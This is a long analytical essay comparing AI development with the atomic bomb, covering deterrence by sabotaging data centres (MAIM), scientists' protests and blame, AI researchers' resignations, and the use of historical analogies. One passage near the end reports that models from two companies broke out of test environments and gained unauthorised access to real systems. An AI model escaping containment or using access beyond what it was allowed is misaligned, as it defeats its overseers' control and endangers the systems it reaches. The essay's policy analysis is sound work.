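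The most recent American commitments are domestic. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

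Audits could reveal a company that ignores its own safety procedures, but they do not limit how powerful a model may become. The companies also hire the auditors, whereas Agency inspectors work for an international body. The accord does nothing to reassure China, because no Chinese inspector takes part. It could still be the kind of beginning Baker recommends if auditors develop methods that foreign inspectors could later use.

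### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Countries that can't agree on limits might still restrain each other by threats. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that they are already close to doing so. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It concerns superintelligence in the usual sense, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The argument has four premises:

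1. A rival's superintelligence threatens a country's survival, whether the rival controls it or loses control of it.
2. The country can learn about the project through espionage.
3. It can disable the project far more easily than the rival can protect it.
4. Both sides know this, so neither expects to be able to finish.

The third premise depends on data centres being vulnerable. Hackers could quietly corrupt a training run or attack the cooling system, and a missile could destroy the building. Building a data centre underground would not stop an insider from sabotaging it, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that doing so would take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars.

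In "Superintelligence Strategy", Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out a ladder of responses to a rival's dangerous AI project, from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to missile strikes and wider hostilities. To keep the situation stable, they want governments to make this ladder known in advance, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted missile defences. Inspections would help governments tell dangerous projects from ordinary commercial ones. They suggest that AI systems could inspect sites and report only whether each one complied. They expect the standoff to allow time for better verification, and do not mean it to last for decades.

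### Detection, thresholds and escalation

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) differs from nuclear deterrence in when a country has to act. Under mutual assured destruction, a country retaliates after an attack, and an attack is hard to mistake, although there have been false alarms. MAIM requires a country to attack before its rival finishes developing the AI, based on an estimate of the rival's progress.

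Such estimates would be poor. A network of about 300 sensor stations detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, but a breakthrough in AI produces no seismic waves to detect. AI companies already keep their strongest models unreleased, and spies who learn that a training run has begun may not know what the model will be able to do. No one has defined the point at which a project becomes threatening enough to attack.

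Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that several companies were already trying to build superintelligence. Those companies have since greatly increased their spending, with no visible sign that fear of sabotage is holding them back. Foreign governments may not yet consider the projects dangerous. If so, deterrence has not started to work, and it will work only if those governments recognise the danger in time.

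Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that researchers can improve algorithms without a giant data centre, and that these improvements make smaller and more scattered sites sufficient for dangerous work. Sabotage could therefore delay superintelligence but probably not prevent it permanently.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that MAIM could lead to war. If companies use AI to find and repair their own security flaws, cyberattacks may stop working, leaving missiles as the only credible threat. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that a rival was training a forbidden model there. Fear would make such mistakes more likely, and the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* suggests that the risks of runaway AI could worry leaders even more than nuclear annihilation did during the Cold War. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not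 reject deterrence, because an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of nuclear war and they can't tell which danger is greater.

The nuclear record gives the third and fourth premises mixed support. The Stuxnet computer virus, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a model of covert sabotage, destroyed many Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and one in Syria in 2007. In June 2025 it began bombing Iran, and the United States joined in nine days later. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but the United States and China do, so a missile strike by either on the other's data centres would risk nuclear war.

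## Scientists' influence and public blame

Governments can negotiate over a weapon or threaten each other's laboratories, but they need scientists and engineers to build it. Those scientists and engineers can argue for limits or refuse to work, and the prospect of public blame may make them more careful. Several of the atomic bomb's builders tried to influence how their government used it. Most failed, but the public still admired them. AI developers now issue similar warnings about their own work, but the public is far more suspicious of the technology.

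### The Franck Report

In October 1941, almost four years before Hiroshima, Roosevelt excluded American scientists from nuclear policy. He did so after Bush brought him the British findings and mentioned that British scientists also advised their government on how to use the weapon. According to Ord, Bush's diaries show that he passed on the order partly to silence two physicists, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton. Ord thinks excluding scientists was a big mistake, because they did much of the best thinking on the subject while politicians spent little time on it. The government could have asked them for written advice without promising to follow it.

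On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, a group of officials and advisers on atomic policy, concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Compton reported this to the project's Chicago laboratory. Seven scientists there, led by the physicist James Franck and including Szilard, finished a response by 11 June.

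*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) first explained why the United States could not rely on its lead. Secrecy would protect it for a few years at most, because the basic physics was common knowledge. It could not monopolize the world's uranium, since a country as large as the Soviet Union would almost certainly find some. A larger arsenal would not prevent a surprise attack and might tempt a frightened enemy to strike first. The remaining choices were to reach an international agreement or to scatter American industry and city-dwellers so widely that no area of 500 square miles was worth attacking.

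The Franck Report's advice on Japan depended on whether an international agreement was possible. If it was, the report recommended that the United States demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of other countries, because a government that had used the weapon without warning would struggle to win trust for a proposed ban. If no agreement was possible, the report argued that the first explosion would start an arms race, so the United States should delay it and extend its lead. This second argument also counts against a demonstration, which would have shown other governments that the bomb worked.

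Franck and colleagues expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union took four. They were less accurate about Japan. They doubted that the first bombs would break its will to fight, but it surrendered six days after Nagasaki. (Historians still argue over how much of this was due to the bombs and how much to the Soviet Union's declaration of war.)

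In June, the Interim Committee's scientific panel (Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton) considered several ideas for demonstrating the bomb, but reported that its members saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Army censors later inked out a full sentence of the Franck Report. They also changed its claim that the bomb was a million times more destructive than a rocket bomb to a thousand times.

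### Szilard's petition

Szilard tried to reach the president directly. In the spring of 1945 he gave a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who refused to pass it on. In July he started a petition. His early draft opposed any use of the bomb in the war against Japan, but he softened it to attract more signatures. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), was dated 17 July and signed by Szilard and 69 others. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its peace terms and Japan had refused them. It also argued that the American lead carried an "obligation of restraint".

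Most of the signers were not well known. They included junior chemists, biologists and research assistants, along with a few senior scientists such as Eugene Wigner. In a poll of 150 Chicago scientists that month, only 15% wanted the military to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective. Another 46% preferred a military demonstration in Japan and 26% an experimental one in the United States, each followed by a new chance to surrender. The other 13% wanted no military use in that war. The phrase "military demonstration" was vague, so officials could count those votes as support for an attack.

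The petition spread quickly at Oak Ridge until the army stopped it, saying it revealed that a usable bomb existed. At Los Alamos, Teller planned to collect signatures, but Oppenheimer talked him out of it. Teller later recalled being told that scientists had no business applying political pressure.

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) reports that Groves had insisted the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who gave it to Groves's deputy, who gave it to Groves. Groves held it until August, when an assistant to the secretary of war filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it. Ord writes that the petition went through Byrnes, but he may be confusing it with the memorandum Byrnes had turned down that spring.

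### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, objected by leaving. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. Rotblat had joined because he feared Hitler would get a bomb first. When it became clear by the end of 1944 that Germany had abandoned its project, he asked for permission to go home.

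The intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick file that accused Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with atomic secrets. Rotblat could easily refute the dated conversations in it, and the chief conceded that the file was worthless. He still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. Rotblat sailed on Christmas Eve with a cover story about his wife in Poland, so his colleagues did not hear his real reasons, which might have persuaded some of them to leave too.

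Holdren's *Retrospective* calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. Rotblat asked others why they stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations were right, and these scientists thought any debate should wait until after the test. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared damaging their careers. Rotblat judged that the scientists who gave these reasons were a minority, and that most scientists had no moral scruples about the work.

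Rotblat's departure did not delay the bomb. But more than a decade later he helped found the Pugwash Conferences, which from 1957 brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War and contributed to the test ban treaty of 1963. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

### The campaign for civilian control

After Hiroshima the scientists could make their case in public, and they had more success. In October 1945 Congress took up the May–Johnson bill, which the War Department had drafted. The bill would have placed atomic energy under a part-time commission that could include serving military officers, and set prison terms of up to ten years for breaking its security rules. The House committee planned a single day of hearings. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence supported the bill at first, but it alarmed many younger scientists.

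Scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos formed associations and sent members to Washington to explain atomic energy to senators and journalists. These groups merged into what became the Federation of American Scientists. Brien McMahon, a senator who agreed with them, introduced a rival bill in December. When another senator tried to give a military board broad powers over the new commission, the scientists and their allies organised a letter-writing campaign, and the Senate settled for a weaker liaison committee. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, and a commission of five civilians took over the programme the following January.

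The scientists did not get everything they wanted. The act also contained the born-secret rule, and Congress toughened its security provisions after learning of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. The scientists had influenced who would run the programme, but they had little influence on how many bombs it made. Civilian control did not lead to restraint, and the American stockpile grew from about ten bombs in 1946 to more than 1,000 in 1953.

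| Effort | What the scientists wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to Roosevelt, 1939 | An American atomic programme | A small committee, and later the Manhattan Project |
| Rotblat's departure, 1944 | To stop taking part | No effect on the bomb |
| Franck Report, June 1945 | A demonstration before any attack | The scientific panel saw no acceptable alternative to military use |
| Szilard's petition, July 1945 | Published terms and a chance for Japan to surrender | Truman never saw it |
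| Civilian-control campaign, 1945–46 | A commission independent of the army | Congress created one |
| Advice against a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, 1949 | Restraint | Truman overruled it |

The timing of these efforts helps explain their results. In 1939 the government had no policy, and in late 1945 Congress was still deciding on one. By June 1945, in contrast, officials had already decided to use the bomb, and the army could keep any objection secret. Bohr's private diplomacy also failed, although he began it a year earlier. The effort that changed the most was the 1939 request to start work on the bomb. Ord credits the scientists with great foresight and some notable successes, including the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, but doubts that their efforts did good overall.

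### Public admiration after 1945

In 1945, pollsters asked Americans mainly about the bombings rather than the physicists. In August, Gallup found that 85% approved of using the bomb on Japanese cities. In a Roper poll for *Fortune* later that year, 23% wished the United States had quickly dropped many more before Japan could surrender, and about 5% thought it should have dropped none. People who approved of the bombings had little reason to blame the physicists who made them possible.

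Surveys of occupational prestige are better evidence of how the public saw the scientists themselves. In 1947 Americans ranked nuclear physicists 18th out of 90 occupations, level with lawyers, although about half of respondents did not know enough about the job to rate it. By 1963 nuclear physicists were tied for third, behind Supreme Court justices and doctors. *The Physicists*, by the historian Daniel Kevles, quotes a writer in *Harper's* who joked that no dinner party was a success without a physicist.

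The government encouraged this admiration. In *The Manhattan Project first created the Bomb. Then they created its story*, Drollette (2026) describes how the project co-opted the press and presented atomic power as benevolent while playing down the suffering in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In August 1946 the *New Yorker* published John Hersey's *Hiroshima*, which gave many Americans their first detailed account of what survivors went through. It made some readers uneasy about the bomb, but Hersey wrote about the victims and hardly mentioned the physicists.

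Attitudes changed slowly and for other reasons. From 1954, fallout from hydrogen bomb tests frightened people, and prominent scientists argued publicly for and against the tests. The angriest attacks on scientists came during the Vietnam War. In 1970 antiwar activists bombed an army-funded mathematics centre at the University of Wisconsin and killed Robert Fassnacht, a physicist who had no connection to the centre. In 1972 protesters in Paris stopped the physicist Murray Gell-Mann from lecturing because he belonged to a group that advised the Pentagon. In Harris polls, confidence in the leaders of science fell steeply between 1966 and 1971, but confidence in most other institutions fell too.

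Americans have also become less sure that the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were justified. In 1990 Gallup found that 53% approved of the bombings, and in 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 35% considered them justified and 31% did not. These polls measure opinion of a government's decision, so they don't show that people have come to blame the scientists.

### Oppenheimer's guilt and the 1954 hearing

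Some scientists judged themselves more harshly than the public did. In October 1945 Oppenheimer told Truman that he felt he had blood on his hands. Truman was furious, and in a letter the following year he called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist". Truman believed that the decision to use the bomb had been the president's, and that Oppenheimer exaggerated his own importance by claiming the guilt.

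In a 1947 lecture, Oppenheimer said that "the physicists have known sin", and that this was knowledge they could not lose. *Time* reported the remark as a frank admission of guilt and added that many scientists had a bad conscience. Oppenheimer later explained that he had meant the sin of pride, because physicists had taken it upon themselves to change the course of history, rather than guilt over the deaths. He never said that he regretted building the bomb. The remark annoyed Lawrence, who replied that physics had not caused him to know sin.

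The Atomic Energy Commission's charges against Oppenheimer at his 1954 security hearing concerned his past ties to Communists, his false statements to security officers about an approach on behalf of Soviet intelligence, and his opposition in 1949 to a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. None of the charges was about building the atomic bomb, though people sometimes describe the hearing as punishment for that. A three-member board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his security clearance. The commission agreed, four to one, citing defects in his character and his associations. The US energy secretary voided the decision in 2022 because the process had been unfair.

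Oppenheimer lost his influence in Washington because of the hearing, and other government scientists learned from it that opposing a weapon could be dangerous. Teller, who had campaigned for the hydrogen bomb and testified against Oppenheimer, kept his influence but lost many friends in physics.

### Why people remember the physicists

In Physics Today's *Why the fascination with Oppenheimer?* (2023), Ryan Dahn points out that people rarely remember who designed a weapon. They hold generals and politicians responsible for the firebombing of Dresden and Tokyo, and few could name the inventors of the firebombs. Truman and the air force decided to bomb Hiroshima, so Dahn thinks people could easily have remembered them instead of the physicists.

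Dahn's explanation is partly the terrible power of the bomb and partly the early publicity. William Laurence of the *New York Times*, who watched the New Mexico test, emphasised the physicists in his articles, and the Smyth Report described them in detail but covered chemists and engineers much less. The historian Rebecca Press Schwartz found that this was because much of the physics was safe to publish, whereas the chemistry and engineering were still secret. The secrecy policy therefore influenced who got the credit for the bomb, and later the blame.

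Dahn gives more weight to people's belief that scientists are morally better than others, which makes it shocking that scientists built such a weapon. The physicists also expressed their doubts unusually well, but he is sceptical of the flattering picture this created, because their doubts did not affect the course of the war. His explanation is plausible, though Physics Today offers no polling to support it. The scientists' campaign for civilian control must also have contributed, because they sought publicity and told audiences how dangerous their invention was.

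### The case for blaming the scientists

The argument that Manhattan Project scientists share the blame for Hiroshima and Nagasaki usually has four premises:

1. They foresaw the harm.
2. They contributed to it.
3. They could have refused.
4. They had some say over how the government used the bomb.

The leading scientists foresaw the dangers of the bomb. Frisch and Peierls warned in 1940 that it would probably kill large numbers of civilians, and Franck's committee described the arms race before it began. Most of the project's 125,000 workers did not foresee these dangers, because Groves told people only what they needed to know for their own jobs, and many did not know they were working on a bomb.

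The scientists clearly contributed as a group, but few of them made a difference individually. Szilard may have made one by persuading the US government to take an interest in nuclear weapons. A junior chemist at Oak Ridge almost certainly did not, because the project could have hired another.

Rotblat's departure is good evidence that scientists could refuse. Szilard (1945) made a similar point about protest in *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*. He argued that Americans blamed ordinary Germans for failing to speak out against the Nazis, even though Germans who protested risked their lives and liberty, while the scientists risked only the displeasure of their superiors.

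He underestimated the consequences of that displeasure. Officials later compiled lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often noted when their employment had ended. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, few of them kept working in the weapons industry after the war, some because they failed to get security clearance and others because they objected to the work. Soldiers assigned to the laboratories had even less freedom, although at least two signed. But losing a career in weapons research is a much smaller sacrifice than the Germans in Szilard's argument would have made, so the third premise holds for most civilian scientists.

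The fourth premise is false for nearly everyone. The exceptions are the four members of the scientific panel, especially Oppenheimer, who also hosted a meeting at Los Alamos in May 1945 where officers and scientists discussed targets. He had much more influence over the attack than his remark about blood on his hands suggests, but far less than Truman.

But the fourth premise may not be necessary. Someone who sells a gun to a customer who has announced a plan to kill someone shares the blame for the killing, even without control over whether the customer shoots. Until Germany's defeat, scientists could reasonably say that they were building a deterrent. After May 1945, the only likely target was Japan, and no one feared that Japan was building a bomb. The scientists who knew this and kept working are the easiest to blame.

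All of this assumes that the bombings were wrong. If they prevented an invasion that would have killed more people, the scientists deserve some of the credit. Ord accepts that an invasion was expected to kill far more people than the bombs did. But he argues that it seemed necessary only because the Allies insisted on unconditional surrender, which Roosevelt had first demanded by a slip of the tongue. Anyone who accepts this argument will blame Truman, Roosevelt and Churchill much more than any physicist.

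### Whether someone else would have built it

The most common defence of the scientists is that somebody else would have built the bomb if they had refused, and in 1939 they feared it would be Hitler. Frisch later explained that he kept working because the idea was fairly obvious and German scientists had probably had it too. Wellerstein (2015) notes in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that many of those who raised the alarm in Britain and the United States were Jewish refugees from Europe, which added to their fear.

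Germany was not racing to build a bomb for most of the war. Belfield (2022) explains in *Are you really in a race?* that its leaders considered a crash programme and decided against it in June 1942. The physicists and the armaments minister, Albert Speer, expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers elsewhere. By September 1942 the United States had spent less than 1% of what its bomb would cost, so it spent nearly all the money after Germany had stopped competing.

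New measurements suggest that Germany was even further behind than historians had thought. Park, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg's last reactor experiment*, modelled the reactor that Werner Heisenberg's team built in April 1945. Each generation of fission produced only 94% as many neutrons as the one before, so the chain reaction died out. To sustain one, the team would have needed about twice as much uranium and 2.2 times as much heavy water, more of each than Germany had. German graphite could not replace the heavy water because it contained too much boron, which absorbs neutrons. Publishing Fermi's graphite measurement would therefore probably have helped Germany less than Szilard feared.

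The Germans could still have made a uranium bomb without a reactor, but they never built the huge enrichment plants it required. So even if the American scientists had refused to work on a bomb, Germany would not have built one by 1945.

The scientists couldn't have known this in 1939, and Belfield grants that joining the project was defensible at the time. Readers of the essay objected that he was judging with hindsight and that even a small chance of a Nazi bomb justified a great deal of work. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail. But ignorance became a weaker excuse as the war went on. Groves had set up the Alsos Mission to find out how far the Germans had got. In November 1944 it captured papers in Strasbourg showing that they had no serious bomb programme, but work at Los Alamos continued at full speed.

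Another version of the defence is that somebody would have built the bomb eventually, and it is probably correct. The Soviet Union had capable physicists and a small programme, and Britain wanted its own bomb. Belfield thinks the American effort may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. His estimate is speculative, but even a delay of less than a decade could have mattered, since Stalin died in 1953 and his successors might have been more willing to accept international control.

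Belfield gives a second example of a country racing a rival that wasn't racing. In the late 1950s American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 American intelligence found that the Soviet Union had four, compared with about 40 American ones. A commenter complained that Belfield had chosen cases that fit his view and only briefly mentioned ones that didn't, such as American officials' belief that the first Soviet bomb was a decade away. Belfield replied that he meant the cases as a warning and was not claiming that most races are mistaken. That limited claim is enough to support his advice to look for good evidence that a rival is racing, and to keep looking after the work has begun.

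### AI developers who warn while they build

Many leading AI developers say their work could be catastrophic but continue it. Posner (2026), in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, compares them to the Manhattan Project scientists, who also understood the risks but felt powerless to limit them. Tallarita found that AI developers' reasons for continuing are "eerily similar" to those of the bomb's builders, and concludes that superintelligence will very likely be built if it is feasible.

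Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make today's models possible, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. When he won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, he said he would do the same again in the same circumstances but regretted that it might turn out badly. He distinguished this regret, which was similar to Einstein's, from guilt over doing something a person knew to be wrong.

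Hinton's excuse that somebody else would have done the work is more convincing for AI than it was for the bomb after 1942, because the competition in AI is real. OpenAI roughly matched Anthropic's best public model eight days after its release in November 2026, so customers would hardly have noticed if either company had stopped. But the excuse doesn't work for the leading companies as a group, because each is the "somebody else" that the others cite. Chinese developers would continue without them, but probably more slowly, since they have fewer chips and have learned partly from American models.

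AI researchers can resign more easily than Rotblat could. In 1944 an intelligence officer kept his reasons for leaving secret from Rotblat's colleagues. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Anthropic still released a more powerful model two months after Coxon left.

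Open letters have a similar record. In March 2023, thousands of people, including prominent AI researchers, signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, but no leading company paused. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for the right to raise concerns without retaliation. A 2025 California law now protects some AI whistleblowers. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026) reports that an assembly of Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders met at the Vatican in July 2026 and urged governments to halt the AI and nuclear arms races.

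Employees have had more success when they threatened something their employer needed. In 2018, thousands of Google staff protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and the company did not renew it. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive, and it did so within days. Employees could presumably use the same threat to demand a slower pace, but enough of them would have to want one, and many own shares in the company.

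Some critics doubt that the warnings are a sign of conscience. Project Ploughshares' *AI’s Oppenheimer moment?* criticises Altman and Elon Musk for warning about AI without reflecting on their own part in it. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. Talk of danger makes a product sound powerful, and sceptics have long suspected a sales tactic. Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt". A public resignation is an unlikely way to promote a former employer, so the suspicion fits executives better.

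### Blame for AI companies

Americans in 2026 are much less enthusiastic about AI than Americans in 1945 were about the bomb. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published in October, found that 64% held that view and only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll in September found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. These results concern the technology itself and do not show whom people would blame if it caused a disaster.

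The lawsuits and public campaigns mostly target companies and their executives. On 14 October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had done in June. Tech Policy Press reported that the eight states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that their complaints describe the chatbot encouraging delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. The courts have not yet ruled on the allegations.

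On 18 November the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", arguing that it warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also criticised the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. They counted over 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Anthropic had already responded to such criticism in general terms, saying that it was taking steps to put safety ahead of speed wherever the two conflicted, as Fortune reported in September.

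The four premises fit AI executives better than they fit the physicists. Many executives have described the danger in public, and they could stop without leaving their country defenceless in a world war. They also decide which models to train and when to release them, whereas the physicists gave their bombs to the army. The case against the executives is weaker in one important respect, because AI has not caused a disaster like Hiroshima. For now, critics can blame them for taking risks and for particular harms, such as those alleged against OpenAI. An engineer who works on one part of a model is more like the junior chemists in Chicago.

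### Whether blame helps control

Blame can make developers more careful if they expect it before they act. The physicists who built the atomic bomb are a poor test of this, because they worked in secret during a popular war and had little reason to expect blame. AI companies have reason to expect it, since their customers can leave and courts can award damages. Lawsuits also let plaintiffs demand internal documents, which makes it harder for a company to claim that nobody warned it.

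People who expect blame may hide their mistakes. Suppose that reporting an incident does *D* damage to a company's reputation, and that hiding it does *H* damage if someone finds out, which happens with probability *p*. A company that cares only about its reputation will report the incident when *D* is less than *p* × *H*. If *p* is 25%, getting caught has to do more than four times as much damage as reporting. If critics are equally harsh about both, the company will do better by hiding the incident.

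In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The announcements brought the companies bad publicity, but outsiders might not have learned of the incidents without them. Such publicity may discourage disclosure, a problem that American aviation has partly solved. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. A similar rule for AI could protect companies that report incidents quickly and punish those that conceal them, while still requiring companies to pay for harm to others.

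Blame can also fall on the wrong people. Of those who worked on the bomb, Oppenheimer and some signers of Szilard's petition suffered most after 1945, because officials punished them for disagreeing with policy. An AI company could likewise force out employees who raise concerns, and outsiders can make this worse if they treat every employee who speaks up as a hypocrite for having worked there. Hubinger's reply to Coxon was unusually candid for someone in his position, and others will keep quiet if such candour mainly attracts abuse.

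Blaming executives avoids part of this problem, because they make many of the decisions. But investors also choose to fund the race, and governments have mostly chosen to let the companies set their own limits. A chief executive who slowed down in response to criticism could lose customers to a competitor that ignored it, so blame will probably work better as pressure for rules that bind every company than as a substitute for them.

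## Whether the nuclear comparison helps

Supporters and opponents of binding rules for AI companies both cite the atomic bomb. Research by political scientists and psychologists on how well people reason from past cases gives some reason for caution. AI policy researchers disagree about whether the nuclear case is worth using at all, and several other technologies are plausible alternatives for comparison.

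### How leaders use analogies

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong examined why the United States sent combat troops to Vietnam in 1965. Officials often compared Vietnam with Korea, where American troops had pushed back a communist invasion in 1950. Khong studied declassified records and interviewed officials, and found that they had relied on the same comparisons in private. This counts against the view of some historians that leaders chose their policies for other reasons and added such comparisons later to persuade the public.

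Khong lists six things a leader can take from an analogy. The table gives his Korean example and the equivalent for people who compare AI with the bomb.

| What the leader wants to know | Taken from Korea in 1965 | Taken from the bomb today |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of situation is this? | Aggression by a communist state | A race between great powers |
| What is at stake? | The spread of communism | National or human survival |
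| What should we do? | Send troops | Start a national project, or an inspection agency |
| Will it work? | Probably, since South Korea survived | Probably, since only nine countries have the bomb |
| Is it right? | Yes, to defend a victim of aggression | Yes, if a worse government would otherwise get there first |
| What could go wrong? | China could enter the war | An arms race or an accidental war |

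The last row helps explain why President Johnson used limited force. China had entered the Korean War when American troops approached its border, so officials feared that invading North Vietnam would bring China in again. Johnson wouldn't have needed this warning about China if he had only wanted an excuse to fight.

George Ball, the under secretary of state, objected to comparing Vietnam with Korea in a long memorandum in October 1964. South Korea had a stable government, the United States had fought there under a UN mandate, and the enemy had openly sent an army across the border. None of this was true of Vietnam, but Ball persuaded few of his colleagues. Khong draws on psychology to explain this. People tend to choose a past case because it comes easily to mind and looks similar on the surface, then interpret new facts to fit it.

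Nuclear weapons come to mind easily, so the comparison's popularity is poor evidence that it fits. People who accept one row of the table also tend to accept the others. For example, someone who accepts that AI is a race between great powers may then accept a national project without asking for separate evidence that one would work.

### Listing likenesses and differences

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught government officials at Harvard, advised officials to separate what they know from what is unclear and what they presume before deciding anything. They also recommended that when somebody mentions a past case, officials write down how it resembles the present one and how it differs.

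One of Neustadt and May's examples is the American swine flu programme of 1976. A soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a flu virus that scientists thought was related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. Officials feared a similar pandemic, and President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. The pandemic never came, and the government stopped the programme in December after reports that some of the more than 40 million people vaccinated had developed a paralysing nerve disorder. Neustadt and May admired a question from Russell Alexander, a public health professor who advised the government. He had asked what new information would change officials' minds, and they had no good answer.

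Klyman and Piliero provide something close to the list that Neustadt and May wanted. Their chart has ten similarities between nuclear weapons and AI, including catastrophic risk and military uses, and ten features that only AI has, including private leadership and falling cost. Counting the entries, which gives a tie, is useless because an entry matters only if it affects the remedy someone is proposing. The three tests described at the start are meant to check this.

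Some of the similarities also belong under "presumed". The chart includes mutual assured destruction, which is a fact about existing nuclear arsenals but only a prediction about AI. Arms races are also doubtful as a similarity. Hatz reports that scholars tend to reject the label for AI competition as a whole because AI has so many uses, though they accept that an arms race in military AI is possible. Third parties can acquire both technologies, but there is a huge difference in how easily they can be copied, because only AI models are easy to copy.

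Alexander's question is a good one for both sides. Supporters of a national AI project could say what evidence about China would make them stop supporting it. Critics of an inspection agency could say what its inspectors would have to be able to measure to win their support. People who can't answer are probably using the nuclear case to defend a view they already held.

### One case with a known ending

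Even a careful comparison rests on a single case, the bomb. Hatz notes that Zaidi and Dafoe raise this problem, along with possible biases in the surviving records. Ord partly answers the single-case problem by treating the Second World War as something of a natural experiment. All five major powers attempted a bomb, so historians can see which obstacles stopped those that failed.

Comparing nuclear programmes works reasonably well for questions about how to build a bomb, but five programmes are a small sample. They were also not independent, since the Soviet Union copied from the American programme and the British joined it. For control after 1945, there is only one history to study, with one early monopoly and one nonproliferation system.

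Knowing how events turned out also changes how people judge them. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how the war had ended, and they rated that ending as more likely than did people who had read only the account. False endings had the same effect. Anyone who knows that the world has avoided nuclear war since 1945 is therefore likely to overrate the arrangements that were in place.

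The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is only weak evidence that the risk has been low. If the risk had been 1% every year, the probability of getting through the 81 years from 1945 to 2026 without a nuclear war would be 0.99⁸¹, or about 44%. If the risk had been 0.1% a year, the probability would be about 92%. Avoiding war is therefore only about twice as likely at the lower risk, and someone who was unsure which risk was correct should still be fairly unsure. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even.

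Tooze has a related complaint about historical analogies. People who are uncertain look to history and find a story with an unspoken happy ending, which in the nuclear case is that governments managed the arms race and the West won the Cold War. They talk more about the Manhattan Project than about Hiroshima. Tooze thinks the comfort of that story leads them to underestimate how new their own situation is.

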